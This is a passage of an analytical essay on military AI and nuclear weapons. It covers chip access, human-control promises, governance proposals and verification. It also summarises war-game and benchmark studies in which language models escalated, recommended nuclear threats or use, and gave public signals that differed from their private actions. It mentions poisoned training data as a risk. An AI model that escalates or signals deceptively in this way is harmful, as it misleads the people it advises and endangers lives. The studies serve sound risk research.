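Chernavskikh's own evidence also suggests that the chip shortage was never a very strong barrier to military use. The models armed forces already used, for tasks such as sorting radar signals, mostly needed much less computing power than foundation models, and even military foundation models were unlikely to run on the most advanced chips.

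In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, an undated article, Bresnick writes that China depends on foreign chips for high-end AI and that American export controls have somewhat impeded its ambitions. He also questions whether its armed forces have enough people with the necessary technical skills. But Chinese companies have produced strong models despite these constraints, so the constraints are unlikely to keep AI out of China's nuclear forces if its leaders want it there.

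Russia is in a weaker position because it cannot make sophisticated microelectronics. After the 2022 sanctions, its government scaled back its AI plans to build up a domestic chip industry first. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025) reports that Russia lags in both supercomputing and large language models. Russia has therefore favoured military uses that, according to T-invariant, depend less on massive computing power, such as guiding attack drones by camera when the enemy jams their signals.

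In 2025, the Russian armed forces began systematically collecting data to support AI, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, by the American research organisation CSIS. The effort concentrates on data about drone operations and strike results, which would be of little use for recognising a nuclear attack. Better chips would not solve the institutional problems that CSIS finds still limit how well Russia's command systems work together.

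Open-weight models would spare India, Pakistan and North Korea much of the cost of developing a foundation model from scratch, but they do not supply radars, satellites or years of sensor records. Su and colleagues note that India has reportedly been negotiating to buy long-range early-warning radars from Russia, which suggests that it still lacks some of the sensors that any warning software would need. A downloaded model is also a security risk, because its new owner cannot inspect billions of parameters for signs that someone poisoned the training data. Putting a foreign company's model inside a nuclear command system would also be uncomfortable for these states.

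Fear could still outweigh that caution. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster. But even perfect tracking of a missile would not reveal whether its warhead was nuclear.

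## Whether human control over nuclear use is enough

The 2024 paper recommends no policies, and Chernavskikh presented it only as groundwork for transparency measures and governance. Policy proposals followed in three reports co-written by Chernavskikh, which SIPRI published in March, June and October 2025. By then, several governments had promised that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The SIPRI authors want all nine nuclear-armed states to make that promise, but they think it covers too little.

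### What governments have promised

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces the promise of human control to July 2022, when France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper to a review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The three states committed to maintaining human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This wording is broad enough that it could cover judging whether a radar track is a missile, which happens well before a president hears of the alarm.

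In February 2023 the United States put the same language into a draft declaration on military AI, but it removed the clause before opening the declaration to other states in November. An American official explained that the subject needed "much more discussion". In their October report, Su and colleagues add that officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected to the principle in private, because they feared that a promise of human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

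The clause appeared again in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than sixty countries endorsed it, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document, but two months later Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly stressed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their wording does not cover the actions that inform the decision, so a government could comply with it even if AI had produced every assessment its leader read.

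The number of nuclear-armed states that have promised to keep human control over nuclear use depends on what counts as a promise. In June 2025, SIPRI put it at just over half of the nine. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven that have made the promise "in some form", including Russia and India. In its October report, SIPRI found no clear official position in either country. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", but that is an opinion about today's technology and does not commit Russia to human control. Neither count includes Israel or North Korea.

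The United States sought a shared commitment from the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), but Russia was reportedly reluctant. Russian officials have argued that it is too early for governance frameworks because states have no common understanding of the subject. Talks among the five have stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also exclude India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, so the five may worry that accepting limits would put them at a disadvantage against those four.

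### Decisions that software has already shaped

Chernavskikh and Palayer argue in SIPRI's June paper that AI is less likely to remove people from nuclear decisions than to make it harder for them to use their judgement. Even a program that recommends nothing can push its users towards escalation through its wording or screen layout. If software condensed hundreds of intelligence reports into one page with three military options and left out a diplomatic one, the president would still make the decision, but without any say in which options were listed.

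Chernavskikh and Palayer also distinguish puzzles from mysteries. Software can predict well where a ballistic missile will land, which is a puzzle, because physics determines the answer. Whether the leader who fired it intends to fire more is a mystery, because nobody can observe an intention. Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on mysteries of this kind, and an officer prone to automation bias might treat the software's answers to both kinds of question as equally reliable.

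Some of this software is already in use. In a 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying that March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, in reference to analyzing large streams of data. It is unclear from the remark whether any of that analysis feeds into attack warning, but the narrow wording that Xi and Biden used would not rule this out.

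The promise does not cover conventional weapons, even though AI-guided drones or missiles could threaten a state's ability to retaliate. It also does not guarantee anyone time to think. Pakistan had endorsed the REAIM clause eight months before India's BrahMos strikes of May 2025. Even with full authority over every weapon, its leaders could still have been unable to consult anyone in the 30 to 45 seconds that the Pakistani adviser described.

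Time was short because the missiles were supersonic and the distance was small, not because of the AI they reportedly used for guidance and target recognition. The figure also comes from a political adviser to one of the two sides. The case is better evidence that human control can be worth little in a fast crisis than that AI has made crises faster.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

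Several researchers have tested what language models would do or recommend in a crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented nations. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. SIPRI's June paper cites the Rivera study as finding that models chose more escalatory options than human participants. That comparison seems to come from Lamparth and colleagues' war game between the United States and China, which offered no nuclear options.

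The models have improved a great deal since then. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one and informed only that model.

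Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight that had a time limit. Payne describes one model as passive until it faced defeat at a deadline, when it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. A government that tested a model only in scenarios without deadlines could therefore badly misjudge it.

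These numbers are small, and the design may have encouraged aggression. Every game produced a winner, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as tolerant of risk. The models also played heads of state, whereas armed forces are more likely to use them as advisers.

Jensen and colleagues tested models in something closer to an advisory role. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, the company building the Thunderforge planning tool for the Pentagon. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

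No model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The average was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias.

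The instability of the answers is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get opposite advice on whether to choose a nuclear option. Consistent answers are not necessarily restrained, though. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

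Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and had no human experts answer them for comparison. Neither they nor Payne tested whether a human leader would follow a model's advice. Their results are good evidence that the choice of model, and even chance, can change the advice a leader gets, but how much that would change the leader's actions is still unknown.

### What a government could gain by giving up control

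Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government might want a computer to launch its nuclear weapons, because automation could make its threats more effective. They don't recommend such systems and call them incredibly dangerous. Most of the debate over human control assumes that no government would want one.

Their argument starts from the problem that a nuclear power may not believe a threat to attack it, because the attack would invite devastating retaliation. The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer would work in a similar way, because the computer would carry out the threat even though doing so was irrational.

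Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) tested this idea with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read one version of an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In some versions Putin would make the final decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically.

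In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, respondents put the chance of a Russian nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would decide. A third used this milder wording with 117 members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz found some advantage for automation in all three experiments but describe the evidence as "somewhat inconsistent".

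The scenario made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality, because respondents learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, since it could secretly keep a way to override the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubt could weaken the threat. Explicit nuclear threats also hurt Russia's interests by increasing British public support for military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament. In the first experiment, however, automating the threat did not significantly add to these effects.

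Others have made a defensive case for automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based response system, because faster and stealthier weapons could destroy its command network before the president could order retaliation. Such a system would make a false alarm far more dangerous, since no one like Petrov would be there to doubt it. But both arguments show that a promise of human control has some substance, because it would rule out something a government might see as useful. This may help explain why some governments are slow to make that promise.

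### From a promise to rules

In March 2025, Su and colleagues proposed governance on two levels. All nine nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems in which advanced AI worried them most, such as parts of NC3 or delivery vehicles, and agree on red lines for them. National rules could cover related conventional systems such as missile defence and underwater surveillance. Su and colleagues prefer rules tied to particular nuclear systems because limits based on a model's technical features would soon be out of date.

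They also suggest that friendly states develop shared standards for testing military AI, including simulated attacks on it. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States could begin under their AUKUS pact. Over the longer term, rivals could exchange test results and set up hotlines for incidents involving AI. In October, Su and colleagues wrote that such a hotline could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. A hotline would be of little use within 45 seconds, but it could help prevent misunderstandings earlier in a crisis.

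The October report also suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. To prevent states from evading it by calling a weapon conventional, the ban might have to cover any autonomous platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Su and colleagues present the ban as an example of a concrete and easily achievable goal. That seems optimistic, because Russia would have to give up or redesign Poseidon, and the United States might have to accept limits on flying the B-21 without a crew.

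A more modest option is to regulate behaviour. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea, and in 1989 on rules against dangerous military activities. Su and colleagues suggest similar procedures for AI-enabled operations, such as tracking submarines. Neither side would have to give up a technology, and each could see at least some violations for itself.

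SIPRI's view of where to negotiate changed during the year. In March, Su and colleagues wrote that a separate forum for AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable. By October they considered one unrealistic because the nuclear powers lack trust in one another and have unequal technology. They now favour existing meetings such as the REAIM summits and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an informal US-launched initiative that brings together officials from more than 40 states inside and outside the NPT.

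### Why compliance is so hard to check

Inspectors can count silos and bombers, but adding AI to a weapon does not necessarily change how it looks. Su and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to verify whether a military system has used AI, and possibly harder to establish how much AI influenced a decision. A government could remove a program before an inspection and reinstall it the next day. Inspectors would need access to the command system itself to learn more, and what they saw could help an enemy disable it. Su and colleagues consider such access practically impossible, even among states that cooperate.

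The promise of human control is also vague. An inspector might confirm that no missile can leave its silo until a human turns a key, but that would not show whether the human had seen any evidence of an attack beyond a software-generated summary.

Governments could still examine their own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, an article from September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authorisation. The United States conducted one in 2022. The article warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI undermines, for example that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately.

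Such reviews need no treaty, and people with security clearance can carry them out without showing anything to a rival. Because the rival sees nothing, the reviews give it little reassurance. They are better for finding a government's own mistakes than for proving that it has kept a promise.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient". Kimball, who wrote it, wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control. They could also discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise called for cooperative security agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards.

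Firebreaks could conflict with the requirement that a valid launch order always get through. A government might fear that an enemy would trigger a firebreak just before attacking. Its engineers would have to show that the firebreak could stop a mistaken launch without ever stopping an authorised one.

Kimball also urges governments to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would address the lack of time more directly than any rule about software, because leaders could wait to learn whether an alarm was real. But they would have to trust that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found that states with launch-on-warning postures appeared to be holding to them more firmly.
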